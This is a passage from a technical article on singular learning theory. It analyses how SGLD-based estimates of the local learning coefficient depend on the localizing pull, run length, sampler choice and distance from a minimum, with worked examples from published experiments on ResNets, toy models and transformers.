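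Since the bound contains β, keeping the same accuracy at a higher β requires smaller A and B, which generally means retaining more modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe β as a control on resolution, with rarer word pairs contributing to the estimate as β rises. The theorem only partly supports this reading, because it gives conditions under which small modes have little effect but does not show that raising β makes their contribution visible. The paper reports no coefficient measurements at different temperatures.

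The theorem's assumptions are also demanding, since it requires nβM < γ, which means M < 30 for the Pythia settings. Chen and Murfet found no figures for large transformers, but they cite a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 150 for a small trained ResNet. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit on M to 120. The condition also means that the pull is stronger than the loss's curvature in every direction, so a quadratic direction contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2.

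### The limit or the curve

Lau and colleagues and Hitchcock and Hoogland all treat the limit λ(w*) as the quantity to estimate, and judge estimates by how close they come to it. By that standard, an estimate of 140 for a regular model with λ = 50,000 is too low by a factor of more than 300. A multiplicity above 1 also biases the estimate, and this bias shrinks only as 1/log(nβ).

LaMont and Wiggins, as well as Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, study the dependence on sample size as a property of learning in its own right. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also departs from the limit, but its purpose is to describe a network's internal computations without redundant parameters. It argues that the tools of singular learning theory are not completely suited to finding degeneracy in those computations, and proposes a version of the theory for finite data.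 It uses this version to derive an effective parameter count, which is the number of parameters that matter to the computation. Chen and Murfet define the coefficient by the limit, but interpret practical estimates as describing a coarser data distribution selected by the temperature.

The argument for using the limit is that λ(w*) is invariant, whereas an effective coefficient changes with the neighbourhood, the units of the weights and the prior. For the same model at the same nβ, the effective coefficient is 128 for the cube and 6 for the ball, so neither number can be compared with other results unless the neighbourhood and scale are stated.

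The main argument against relying on the limit is that the available data may never approach it. In the spectrum example with 100,000 parameters, λ = 50,000 correctly describes a regime that begins at more than 10¹⁰ samples, but at 72,000 samples the complexity penalty rises by only 140 for each unit of log n. The limit can also change with differences in the truth that no data set of realistic size could reveal. Taken literally, the limit is uninformative for a network stored on a computer. The network's weights have finitely many possible values, as the mean does in the integer example, so V(ε) stops shrinking once ε is small enough, and the exponent is zero. Finding λ for the continuous model requires measuring at a scale coarser than the rounding.

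The disagreement matters less when the effective coefficient stays nearly constant over a wide range of nβ. The value on such a plateau is the slope of the complexity penalty throughout that range and the natural estimate of λ, though the coefficient may change again at larger nβ. The function aw² + w⁴ has one plateau at 1/4 and another at 1/2, while the model with curvatures i⁻² has none until nβ exceeds d². Measuring at several temperatures can show whether the curve has a plateau, provided the neighbourhood stays the same.

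## Does a Gaussian pull towards the parameter define the same quantity as a ball?

A Gaussian pull does not in general define the same quantity as a ball. The definition restricts w to a small ball around w*, while practical estimators allow any w in the parameter space and weight it by a Gaussian centred on w*. If the strength of the pull stays fixed as the number of samples n grows, the result eventually depends on the most degenerate or lowest-loss region anywhere in the space. If the pull is too strong for the available data, the result omits flat directions near w*.

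### The estimator

Lau and colleagues estimate the local learning coefficient by

λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n,

where E is the average over parameters w drawn with density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2).

This is the posterior value from the finite-temperature theory, with the empirical loss L_n in place of L and a Gaussian in place of the prior on the ball. Where the loss is flat, the Gaussian gives each coordinate a standard deviation of 1/√γ. (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* prints the penalty without the factor ½, but its sampling rule matches the version with it.)

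Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at w* and repeatedly takes a small step towards higher density, using a gradient computed on a random batch of data, and adds Gaussian noise to each step. The average loss along this path, usually without its initial part, replaces E[L_n(w)]. With step size ε and batch loss L_m, each step changes w by

(ε/2) [γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L_m(w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε.

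A theorem of Watanabe's justifies the estimator for a ball. If β is proportional to 1/log n, the expected value of λ̂ converges to λ(w*) under the usual technical conditions. The theorem requires a closed and bounded region, which the Gaussian does not provide. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the Gaussian version also yields λ(w*) under suitable conditions on γ, but do not specify them. In a revised paper that cites work from 2026, Hitchcock and Hoogland use the same Gaussian and still say the theorem does not cover it.

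### A weak pull finds distant minima

A Gaussian is smooth and positive everywhere, so using it as the prior doesn't change the learning coefficient of a bounded parameter space. If w* is a global minimum, γ is fixed and the integral is exact, the Gaussian version therefore gives the global coefficient as n goes to infinity, even if the local coefficient at w* is different.

Take K = w1²w2⁴ and w* = (0, 1). Near w*, K is quadratic in w1, so λ(w*) = 1/2. The line w2 = 0 lies at distance 1 from w* and has coefficient 1/4. If we ignore sampling noise, the posterior weight near w* shrinks in proportion to (nβ)^(−1/2), while the weight near the line w2 = 0 shrinks in proportion to e^(−γ/2) (nβ)^(−1/4). These two expressions are equal when nβ = e^(2γ).

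This comparison leaves out constants, but they nearly cancel the factor log n in β, so the switch comes near n = e^(2γ). For γ = 10, exact integration puts the estimate halfway between 1/2 and 1/4 at about n = 6 × 10⁸, and e^20 is about 5 × 10⁸. The exact integral gives these estimates at (0, 1):

| n | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 10⁶ | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
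| 10⁹ | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

With γ = 1, the estimate is wrong by a factor of two even at n = 1,000. With γ = 10, it rises towards 1/2 and then falls towards 1/4 without reaching the correct value. The three-parameter network behaves similarly at a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1, where λ(w*) = 1. The exact integral there with γ = 1 and n = 1,000 gives 0.48, because most of the weight lies near the plane b = 0.

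A region with lower loss causes a larger error. In the regression model with h(w) = 0.1 + w⁴ − w⁵, the local minimum at w = 0 has a loss 0.005 above the global minimum at w ≈ 1.07. With γ = 10, the Gaussian reduces the weight at the global minimum by a factor of e^5.8, but at n = 100,000 the lower loss raises it by a factor of e^43. The average loss then falls below L(w*), so the estimate at w = 0 is about −43, although λ(0) = 1/4.

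### A strong pull hides directions

Suppose the loss rises as hw²/2 along one direction. The estimator's density is then a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ) in that direction, so the direction contributes

nβ · (h/2) · 1/(nβh + γ) = nβh / (2(nβh + γ)).

The correct contribution is 1/2. The formula comes close to 1/2 only if γ is much smaller than nβh, and gives 1/4 if the two are equal.

In 2023, Lau and colleagues applied the estimator to a network with 1.9 million weights that classifies MNIST digits, using n = 60,000 and γ = 100, and got estimates of about 1,000. These settings give nβ ≈ 5,450, so a direction with curvature 0.018 contributes 1/4 to the estimate. The pull removes most of the contribution of any direction with curvature well below 0.018, so a single estimate is not enough to tell such a direction from a free one.

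The error is larger for degenerate directions. If K = w⁴ and the Gaussian dominates, the average of w⁴ is 3/γ², so the direction contributes about 3nβ/γ² instead of 1/4. With n = 1,000 and γ = 100, this is 0.04. With the same n and γ, a direction with K = w² contributes 0.37 instead of 1/2. A value of γ that suits a quadratic minimum can therefore be far too large for a quartic one.

### Which strengths avoid both errors

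Suppose first that w* is a global minimum, that the nearest more degenerate minimiser has coefficient λ′, and that its distance from w* is r. The weight near w* scales as (nβ)^(−λ), and the weight near the other minimiser as e^(−γr²/2) (nβ)^(−λ′). The first is larger, apart from constants, if

γ > 2(λ − λ′) log(nβ) / r².

For an upper limit, suppose that K is homogeneous of degree q around w*. Measuring displacements in units of 1/√γ then shows that the estimate depends only on nβ/γ^(q/2). It approaches λ(w*) if

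γ is much smaller than (nβ)^(2/q).

The upper limit on γ is nβ for a quadratic minimum and √(nβ) for a quartic one. A logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power, so γ = C log(nβ) satisfies both conditions for large n if C is large enough. No fixed γ satisfies the lower bound for every n.

In the three-parameter network at a1 = a2 = 0, b = 1, the gap λ − λ′ is 1/2 and r is 1, so γ must exceed log(nβ) and stay far below nβ. At n = 1,000 these limits are 5 and 145, and neither error is negligible between them. For example, γ = 20 gives 0.83 instead of 1. At n = 10⁶ the limits are 11 and 72,000, and any γ from 50 to 500 gives at least 0.99. A network of 100 separate copies has the same lower limit, since the gap and r² both grow a hundredfold.

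This argument does not extend to a minimum that is not global. If a region at distance r has a loss lower by Δ, the pull has to offset a factor of e^(nβΔ), which requires γ to be at least about 2nβΔ/r². The pull must then grow in proportion to nβ, which amounts to adding a fixed quadratic term to the loss. A direction with curvature h contributes at most

h / (2(h + 2Δ/r²)),

however large n is, and the contribution of a quartic direction goes to zero. With Δ = 0.005 and r = 1, a direction with h = 1 contributes 0.495, but one with h = 0.01 contributes only 0.25. If the estimator integrates exactly over a space that contains a lower minimum, no choice of γ as a function of n makes it converge to λ(w*). The conjecture therefore needs a further restriction at such a minimum, such as a bounded region around it.

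A Gaussian also differs from a small ball when there are many parameters. With a million free directions and γ = 100, each coordinate typically moves by 0.1, but the whole parameter moves by about √(10⁶/100) = 100. The pull limits movement in each direction separately, so a γ that keeps every weight close to its trained value may not keep the parameter in a small ball.

### The sampler often does the localizing

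A Langevin path starts at w* and may have to cross parameters with a higher loss to reach another region, so its estimate can differ from the exact integral's. The expected time to cross such a barrier grows roughly as the exponential of nβ times the barrier's height. In the regression example, the loss rises by 0.0115 between w = 0 and the global minimum, so at n = 100,000 the exponent is about 100, and a path that starts at w = 0 will not cross in any realistic time. With γ = 10, averaging over only the region around w = 0 gives an estimate just over 0.22, close to the correct 1/4, while the exact integral gives −43.

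Some regions have no barrier between them. For example, K = w1²w2⁴ is zero along the line w1 = 0 from (0, 1) to the origin, so only the pull and the length of the run limit how far an SGLD path travels along it. In a flat direction like this, T steps of SGLD produce a variance of about εT while the pull has little effect. A pull of strength γ would eventually produce a variance of 1/γ, so a short run restricts the path about as much as a pull of strength 1/(εT) would.

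The effect is large in published experiments. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and, in the runs with different learning rates, 3,000 steps per estimate. Over such a run, the injected noise moves a free weight by about 0.02, while the Gaussian would allow a standard deviation of 1. The run length restricts the path as much as a pull of about 1,700 would, and the actual pull of 1 changes the movement by less than 0.1%. In the MNIST experiment, with ε = 10⁻⁵ and 400 steps, the run length was equivalent to a pull of 250, compared with the γ = 100 they set.

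A short run also hides flat directions. After T steps, and ignoring the pull, a quadratic direction contributes

½ (1 − e^(−εTnβh)),

which is far below 1/2 unless h is well above 1/(εTnβ). Lau and colleagues varied γ from 10 to 1,000 and the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 on MNIST. Their estimates rose with the number of steps, and a large γ had an effect similar to that of a short run. Networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent had higher estimates than those trained by entropy-SGD, a method that seeks wide minima, and this ordering was fairly robust to both settings.

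They later advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and using only the samples after that point. They warn that even a slow upward slope in the loss can mean a serious underestimate. If a path falls into a region of lower loss, they suggest smaller steps, a shorter run, or a larger γ, though a larger γ risks overwhelming the gradient of the loss. A shorter run or a stronger pull localizes the sampler more, but also removes flat directions.

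Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the "effective support" of these runs, the region they cover in practice, as a central open problem. There is no proof even that SGLD converges to the Gaussian-weighted posterior for the models they test. The standard convergence proofs require the gradient of the log density to grow at most linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever N is at least 2. The Gaussian adds only a linear term to the gradient, which cannot correct this.

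### Tests on monomials

In their 2023 preprint, Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on regression models whose slope is a product of powers of w1 and w2. The true slope was zero, w* was the origin, n was 1,000 and the noise had variance 1/4. They repeated each test ten times with SGLD at γ = 1, using 10,000 steps of size 0.0005 and gradients computed from all the data. For comparison, they ran the No-U-Turn Sampler, a more careful Markov chain method, under a uniform prior. The table gives the mean estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

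| Slope | λ(w*) | No-U-Turn Sampler | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0.50 | 0.43 (0.12) | 0.47 (0.13) |
| w2 | 0.50 | 0.41 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.11) |
| w1w2 | 0.50 | 0.33 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.14) |
| w1w2² | 0.25 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.12) |
| w1w2³ | 0.17 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.11 (0.07) |

All ten means are too low, and much of the shortfall comes from the estimator. Lau and colleagues subtracted the empirical loss at the true parameter instead of at the minimum of L_n. For one quadratic direction, this lowers the expected estimate from 1/2 to ½(1 − β), which is 0.43 at n = 1,000. The first two rows agree with that value.

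The slope w1w2 has multiplicity 2 at the origin, which lowers the estimate further. Exact integration with γ = 1 and no sampling noise gives 0.37. For w1w2² it gives 0.22, and sampling noise lowers this to about 0.18. The SGLD mean of 0.14 is compatible with 0.18, given a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs.

In seven further tests, Lau and colleagues used priors that are zero at the origin, which changes the correct coefficient. For the slope w1w2 with a prior proportional to |w1w2|, the correct λ is 1, and SGLD estimated 0.92. Reducing the step size to 0.0001 with the same number of steps lowered this estimate to 0.75. It also lowered the estimate for w1w2² under the uniform prior from 0.14 to 0.10. We would expect lower estimates if the shorter paths missed part of the posterior.

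The preprint also shows sample paths for three values of γ, the strength of the pull. With γ = 0.0001, the paths wandered far from w*. With γ = 10,000, the Gaussian dominated the loss, and the formula for a quadratic direction gives a contribution of only 0.03 in these models. With γ = 1, the paths stayed closer to w* without the Gaussian dominating the loss. In all these tests, w* is one of the most degenerate minima of its model, so a path cannot lower the estimate by drifting to a more degenerate one.

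Another test does allow this, using the loss (w1 − 1)² (w1² + w2²)⁴ up to a constant factor. Its local learning coefficient is 1/2 on the line w1 = 1 and 1/4 at the origin. Lau and colleagues set γ = 0.2, ran 5,000 steps of size 0.0001 from the origin and from the point (1, 0.3), and repeated this 500 times. The estimates clustered around the correct value for each starting point.

The Gaussian cannot explain this result. The starting points are about 1.04 apart, so the factor exp(−γ|w − w*|²/2) falls only from 1 to 0.90 between them. The two exact posteriors are almost the same distribution, so exact integration would give nearly equal estimates at both points. SGLD gave different estimates because most paths did not spend enough time in the other region.

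### A benchmark with known local values

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compares SGLD with a full-gradient sampler that accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. The test network has ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. For n between 100 and 100,000, the two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on large data sets. This suggests that random batches introduce little error here. This network's exact coefficients are unknown, so the agreement does not show that either estimate equals λ(w*).

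Hitchcock and Hoogland use their exact local values for deep linear networks to compare SGLD with four other methods. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt each weight's movement using its past gradients. SGHMC adds momentum, and SGNHT also adjusts its friction during the run. Every run uses γ = 1, n = 10⁶ and 50,000 steps, and only the last 10% of the steps count. Each comparison covers 100 learning problems.

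At the most degenerate parameters of networks with about 100,000 to 100 million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. In the larger networks, they also ranked pairs of coefficients correctly more often. Their advantage was less clear at 100,000 weights, and it was smaller at 100 million than at 10 million.

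The results differed at less degenerate parameters, which were tested in networks of up to about 10,000 weights. SGLD was accurate there but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate parameters of networks of the same size. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated the coefficient at the less degenerate parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Drift towards more degenerate minima is an unlikely cause, because it should lower the estimates. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best across both kinds of parameter at this size.

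The choice of sampler therefore affects the estimate even when γ, n and the network stay the same. When exact values are unavailable, it also matters whether a sampler's failures are easy to notice. If its step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD produces estimates far above the maximum of d/2 or stops with numerical errors. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried RMSPropSGLD on single attention heads of a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile. It gave consistent estimates over training, whereas SGLD sometimes gave plausible but inaccurate ones with no obvious warning.

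## What does the number mean at a parameter that is not a minimum?

The local learning coefficient is defined only at local minima of the population loss. But the estimator returns a number at any parameter, and researchers often run it on networks that are still training. Away from a minimum, that number depends on how far the loss can fall nearby and on the sampler's settings, as well as on the geometry that the coefficient describes.

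### The volume definition away from minima

If the gradient ∇L is not zero at w*, the loss is nearly linear in a small ball around w*, so about half of the ball has a lower loss than w*. Whenever the ball contains points with lower loss, V(ε) does not shrink to zero as ε → 0, so the exponent is 0 for every model.

Replacing the difference u = L(w) − L(w*) with its absolute value also gives an uninformative answer. If the gradient at w* is not zero, u can serve as one of the coordinates near w*. The points with |u| ≤ ε then form a slab whose thickness is proportional to ε, so the exponent is 1 for every model, even one with a billion parameters. In the three-parameter network, the point a1 = b = 1, a2 = 0 has K = ½ and gradient (1, 0, 1), so its exponent is 1.

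Another option is to measure the loss from its lowest value in the ball. The loss reaches that value on the ball's surface, and the parameters whose loss is within ε of it form a thin cap there with volume proportional to ε^((d+1)/2). A cube with one face perpendicular to the gradient would give an exponent of 1, so the result depends on the shape of the neighbourhood.

At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the loss still falls in some directions. The one-sided exponent is again 0. For the absolute value, take a non-degenerate saddle, where the loss is a sum of squares with both signs. The parameters with the same loss as w* form a cone. At distance r from the saddle, the slab around the cone has thickness proportional to ε/r, and the cone's cross-section grows as r^(d−2), so

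V(ε) ≈ c ε ∫ r^(d−3) dr.

The integral is finite in three or more dimensions, and the exponent is 1. In two dimensions the integral diverges at zero and produces a factor of log(1/ε), so the exponent is still 1 but m = 2. The exponent at a degenerate saddle can be smaller than 1 but cannot be larger, because any surface that separates higher from lower losses is surrounded by a slab whose volume is at least proportional to ε.

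The free-energy definition also fails. If the gradient at w* has length g, the lowest loss in a ball of radius r around w* is about gr below L(w*). The local free energy minus nL_n(w*) is then about −ngr, which decreases without bound as n grows, even after dividing by log n.

### The estimator in a quadratic bowl

The estimator multiplies nβ by the difference between the average sampled loss and the loss at w*. We can calculate it exactly for a quadratic loss, ignoring sampling noise and assuming that the sampler reaches equilibrium. Let w* lie some distance from the bottom of the bowl. Consider one direction with curvature h, and let Δ be the part of the excess loss that comes from the displacement in that direction. Write

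s = nβh / (nβh + γ).

The sampling density is a Gaussian whose centre lies a fraction s of the way from w* to the bottom. The excess loss at the centre is (1 − s)²Δ, and the spread of the samples adds s/(2nβ). Subtracting Δ and multiplying by nβ gives this direction's contribution,

s/2 − nβΔ s(2 − s).

With a weak pull, s is close to 1 in every direction, and the estimate becomes

d/2 − nβ × (excess loss at w*).

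The samples settle around the bottom of the bowl wherever w* is, so the estimate is the bowl's coefficient, d/2, minus nβ times the height of w* above the bottom. When nβ is large, the same holds for a singular minimum, with λ in place of d/2. For n = 10⁶ and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,400. A bowl with 1,000 directions has λ = 500, so the estimate is negative when the loss at w* exceeds the minimum loss by more than about 0.007.

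With a strong pull, s is close to nβh/γ. Adding up the directions gives

nβ tr(H)/(2γ) − (nβ)²|∇L|²/γ,

where H is the Hessian at w* and tr(H), its trace, is the sum of the curvatures. This formula does not require a bowl, because a strong pull keeps the samples so close to w* that only the slope and curvature there matter. The first term measures steepness and, unlike a learning coefficient, changes with the units of the weights. The second term accounts for the samples' drift downhill.

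Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/γ, so once the pull is strong, making it stronger cannot turn a negative estimate positive. In a bowl with equal curvatures, a stronger pull can turn a positive estimate negative, because the estimate is positive only if the excess loss is below d/(2nβ(2 − s)). In the example, this limit falls from 0.0069 for a weak pull to 0.0035 for a strong one.

At the point a1 = b = 1, a2 = 0 of the three-parameter network, the estimate is negative whether the pull toward the starting point is weak or strong. With n = 1,000, nβ is about 145. With a weak pull, the samples reach the plane of optimal parameters, and the estimate is about ½ − 145 × ½, or −72. With a strong pull (γ = 10,000), the samples stay near the starting point, and the estimate is about −4.

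### How a descending point can have a positive estimate

A pull can hide a slope if the slope lies along a flat direction and the other directions are steep. Take 1,000 directions of curvature 1, all at their minimum, and one further direction of curvature 0.001 in which w* is 5 units from the bottom. The excess loss is 0.0125. With nβ = 72,400, the estimates are:

| γ | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | −404 |
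| 1,000 | 375 |
| 10,000 | 426 |
| 100,000 | 209 |

With γ = 1, the samples slide down the flat direction. At 1,000 and 10,000, the pull mostly prevents this while leaving the steep directions nearly free, and the estimate is close to 500, the value the steep directions would give by themselves. At 100,000, the pull suppresses the steep directions too. The estimates at the middle values of γ look reasonable even though w* is not a minimum.

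A saddle can also have a positive estimate. A direction of curvature −h contributes −nβh/(2(γ − nβh)) as long as γ exceeds nβh. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a minimum with 1,000 directions of curvature 1 has an estimate of 89, and adding ten directions of curvature −1 lowers it only to 88. If γ were below nβh, the samples would move down the directions of negative curvature until the shape of the loss stopped them.

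### Where stochastic gradient descent ends

A training run can end at a minimum of the empirical loss L_n that is not a minimum of the population loss L. In a regular model that fits the truth, the population loss at such an endpoint exceeds its minimum by d/(2n) on average. The estimator still gives d/2 when the pull toward the endpoint is weak, because it uses only L_n. If the sampler instead uses a fresh data set of the same size, the endpoint no longer minimizes the sampled loss, and the expected estimate falls to (d/2)(1 − 2β), which is 14% too low at n = 10⁶.

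The difference between the training loss L_n and the population loss L matters more when there are fewer samples than parameters. If a linear regression with 1,000 weights fits 100 samples exactly, L_n is quadratic in only 100 directions and flat in the other 900. The estimate therefore approaches 50 as the pull weakens, which is correct for L_n, but the coefficient for L is 500.

Other runs end slightly above a minimum, because each training step uses a random batch and the noise in the gradient keeps the weights moving. Suppose this noise acts like a temperature, so that the endpoint resembles a draw from a posterior with some value t0 in place of nβ. Its average excess loss is then λ/t0, and the average weak-pull estimate is

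λ(1 − nβ/t0).

The estimate is close to λ only if the sampler is much hotter than the training noise, and it is negative if the sampler is colder. Reducing the learning rate late in training would therefore raise the estimate even if the network stayed in the same bowl. For example, with λ = 500 and nβ = 72,400, lowering the network's excess loss from 0.003 to 0.001 raises the estimate from 283 to 428.

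This may also explain why higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum went with lower estimates in Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments. All three usually keep the weights further above the minimum loss. The effect must be small in the runs whose training loss reached zero, because the loss can't exceed its minimum by more than its own value. With 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, so a remaining loss of 0.001 lowers the estimate by at most 4.6. The effect could have been much larger earlier in those runs, when the loss was still high.

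Finally, training can stop while the loss is still falling. Strictly, this is true of any network that classifies all its training examples correctly and is trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Scaling up the final layer always lowers such a network's training loss, so the loss has no minimum at finite weights. The slope may be tiny when training stops, but a long enough sampling run would move down it.

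A slope also remains if the sampler uses a different loss from the one minimised in training. In another set of ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues added a penalty α|w|² to the training loss but left it out when sampling. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the cross-entropy has gradient −2αw, so the sampler can lower the cross-entropy by enlarging the weights. With their settings, α = 0.01 and weights of squared length 100, this slope would lower the estimate by about 41. They found that stronger penalties went with lower estimates. The slope could explain part of that trend, although stronger penalties also shrink the weights, which reduces the slope.

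### The test on linear networks

Lau and colleagues tested their estimates on deep linear networks, whose global coefficients are known. They drew random architectures with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters. The true weights were random normal numbers, and each matrix had a 50% chance of being replaced by one of random rank. They estimated the coefficient at the true weights, which are a minimum by construction, and at the end of a 50,000-step training run with learning rate 0.01 and momentum 0.9. Both estimates followed the known values over the whole range of sizes.

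There were about 100 networks at each size up to 1 million parameters, 93 at 10 million and 54 at 100 million. Computing resources limited the number of runs, and some failed because their sampling chains diverged. Lau and colleagues chose the sampler's settings once for each size. The chains' acceptance rates, a measure of numerical error, suggest that some of the remaining estimates are unreliable.

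The test covers only the mildest departures from a minimum. The training outputs had no noise, and there were at least 100,000 samples for networks with at most 3,000 inputs. Any weights that fit such data exactly must compute the true linear map, so every global minimum of L_n is also a minimum of L. Without noise, each example's gradient is also zero at a perfect fit, so the weights can settle there instead of fluctuating at a higher loss. The result shows that 50,000 training steps brought the networks close enough to a minimum for the estimator to work. It doesn't show how the estimator behaves with noisy labels, memorised data or unfinished training.

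### Negative estimates in the toy model

Chen and colleagues found many negative estimates of the coefficient while training their six-input toy model. They started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100, trained each on 1,000 examples, and estimated the coefficient with γ = 1 and 500 sampling steps. The estimates were negative at the most degenerate of the critical points where training paused.

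They traced the problem to sampling chains that fell from the critical point into a region of lower loss. The weak-pull formula shows how large the effect can be. With 1,000 examples, nβ is about 145. If a chain starts at a given critical point and spends all its time around the 6-gon, which has coefficient 8.5 and loss 0.0482, the estimate is 8.5 minus 145 times the difference in loss:

| Starting point | Loss | Coefficient | Estimate after a fall to the 6-gon |
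|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 4-gon | 0.1111 | not known | −0.6 |
| Dead network | 0.3333 | 0 | −33 |

The 5-gon's estimate stays positive and would look plausible, so a positive sign does not rule out a fall. Lau and colleagues note that a negative sign can mean either that w* is not near a local minimum or that the sampler has left a genuine one.

Chen and colleagues point out that even the negative estimates put the critical points in the right order of degeneracy. But when the sampler falls to lower loss, the estimate depends mainly on the loss at the starting point, so it ranks the points by loss. In this model, critical points with higher loss are also more degenerate, so ranking by loss gives the same order.

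They removed the negative values by tuning the sampler separately for each group of critical points. The step sizes ranged from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the highest losses to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the lowest, and the estimates for 18 kinds of critical point then ranged from 0 to 9.9. This tuning requires knowing which critical point one is at. They did not know this in advance along a training run, so they used uniform settings there. They also discarded chains that fell below the starting loss, which makes a negative estimate unlikely at any parameter. A positive estimate is therefore weak evidence that the parameter is a minimum.

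### Stable estimates during transformer training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) estimates the coefficient throughout the training of two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The paper acknowledges that the checkpoints are typically not minima of the population loss, but the estimates were stable from start to finish when the pull was strong enough.

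They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate levelled off. In the language model, the first two stages matched learning word pairs and then longer common phrases. The next two matched the formation of attention heads that together let the model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. All five training runs, each with a different random seed, showed these four stages. The regression model had five stages, again in all five runs.

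This agreement is good evidence that the estimate responds to real changes in the network, but it does not show that the estimate equals a learning coefficient, because the slope and curvature also change as a network develops. The stage boundaries also don't have to be near-minima. The first two boundaries are clearly visible in the loss for the regression model, but not for the language model.

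Some of the stability comes from the procedure. Hoogland and colleagues advise choosing the smallest γ that keeps chains from escaping to better optima, so they selected settings for which the estimates don't collapse. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve. With fresh noise, the curve was rougher but kept its shape.

The settings also reduce the effect of a slope. If the gradient has constant length g along the sampler's path, the samples have moved downhill by an average of

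(nβg/γ)(1 − e^(−εγτ/2))

after τ steps of size ε. Multiplying this distance by g and nβ, and averaging over the steps that count, gives the amount by which the slope lowers the estimate. The next table applies the formula to published settings.

| Network | nβ | γ | Effect of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, varying learning rate | 4,600 | 1 | −6,100 g² |
| Toy model with six inputs | 145 | 1 | −2,400 g² |
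| Regression transformer (2025) | 30 | 0.01 | −73 g² |
| Regression transformer (2024) | 67 | 67 | −67 g² |
| Two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | −4 g² |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | −0.2 g² |

The same gradient lowers the estimate about 600 times as much with the toy model's settings as with the language model's. Gradients of different losses are not directly comparable, but this difference is large enough to matter. Hoogland and colleagues give the language model's γ as 100 in one place and 200 in another, and the second value would halve the gradient's effect on that model's estimate. They based nβ on the batch size instead of the size of the data set because the smaller value made sampling easier. A small nβ also makes the estimator less sensitive to unfinished training.

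The 2025 row comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which used a pull several thousand times weaker than Hoogland and colleagues used on a similar task. A slope has nearly the same effect in both, because the 2025 paper's chains took only 4,000 very small steps and so could not move far. A small γ therefore does not mean that the sampler was free to descend.

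Reducing the effect of the slope also reduces the contribution of flatter directions to the estimate. In the language model, a direction needs a curvature of 4.6 to contribute even 1/4, and much flatter directions contribute in proportion to their curvature. Hoogland and colleagues have some evidence that the estimate measures more than curvature. In the regression model, the estimates showed clear stage boundaries that statistics of the Hessian did not. The pull there is weaker relative to nβ, so a direction needs a curvature of only 1 to contribute 1/4. Steep directions then count about equally in the estimate, whereas a few very steep ones can dominate the Hessian's trace.

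Hitchcock and Hoogland obtained consistent curves for single attention heads with RMSPropSGLD. This makes a numerical artefact less likely, but there is no exact value at those checkpoints to compare the estimates with.

### Proposed explanations

Hoogland and colleagues call the estimator's stability away from minima an open problem. They speculate that training keeps the network in a slowly moving equilibrium, and that the estimator measures the local learning coefficient of a different loss, "a potential for which the current parameter actually *is* at a critical point".

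Subtracting the linear function ∇L(w*)·(w − w*) from any loss produces one with zero gradient at w*, so the existence of such a loss is not enough to explain the estimate. We also need to identify which loss the estimator measures and why w* should be a minimum of it. The example with one flat direction suggests one answer. If the network has settled in its steep directions and is drifting slowly along flat ones, the loss restricted to the steep directions has a minimum at w*, and a suitable γ confines the samples to those directions. This requires a clear gap between steep and flat curvatures. Without a gap, changing γ changes which directions contribute to the estimate, and no single restricted loss corresponds to it.

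Chen and Murfet propose using the loss under their coarser data distribution, which omits the small modes, as an alternative. They argue that if this distribution contains only the patterns the network has learned, a trained parameter is more likely to be a minimum of the coarser loss than of the true one. A network may lack the capacity to memorise rare word pairs, and the gradient towards fine distinctions may be small until it has learned the coarse ones. They say they do not completely resolve the question.

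Their theorem shows that the estimates for the true and the coarser distribution are close, but it does not show that w* is a minimum of either loss. The explanation also weakens as the gradient of the true loss at w* grows. If w* is a critical point of the coarser loss, that gradient must be shorter than the constant A in their bound. With the Pythia settings, and with their constants Q and M both equal to 10, the bound on the difference between the estimates is then more than five times the length of the gradient, so a gradient of length 1 would allow the estimates to differ by more than 5. The slope formula gives a direct effect of only about 0.2 for the same gradient, so the sampler's settings may already account for the stability.

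The number is also hard to interpret while a network is learning a pattern. The pattern is then neither fully learned nor negligible, so w* may not be a minimum of the loss, whether the pattern is included or left out. Researchers studying training most want to measure these transitions.

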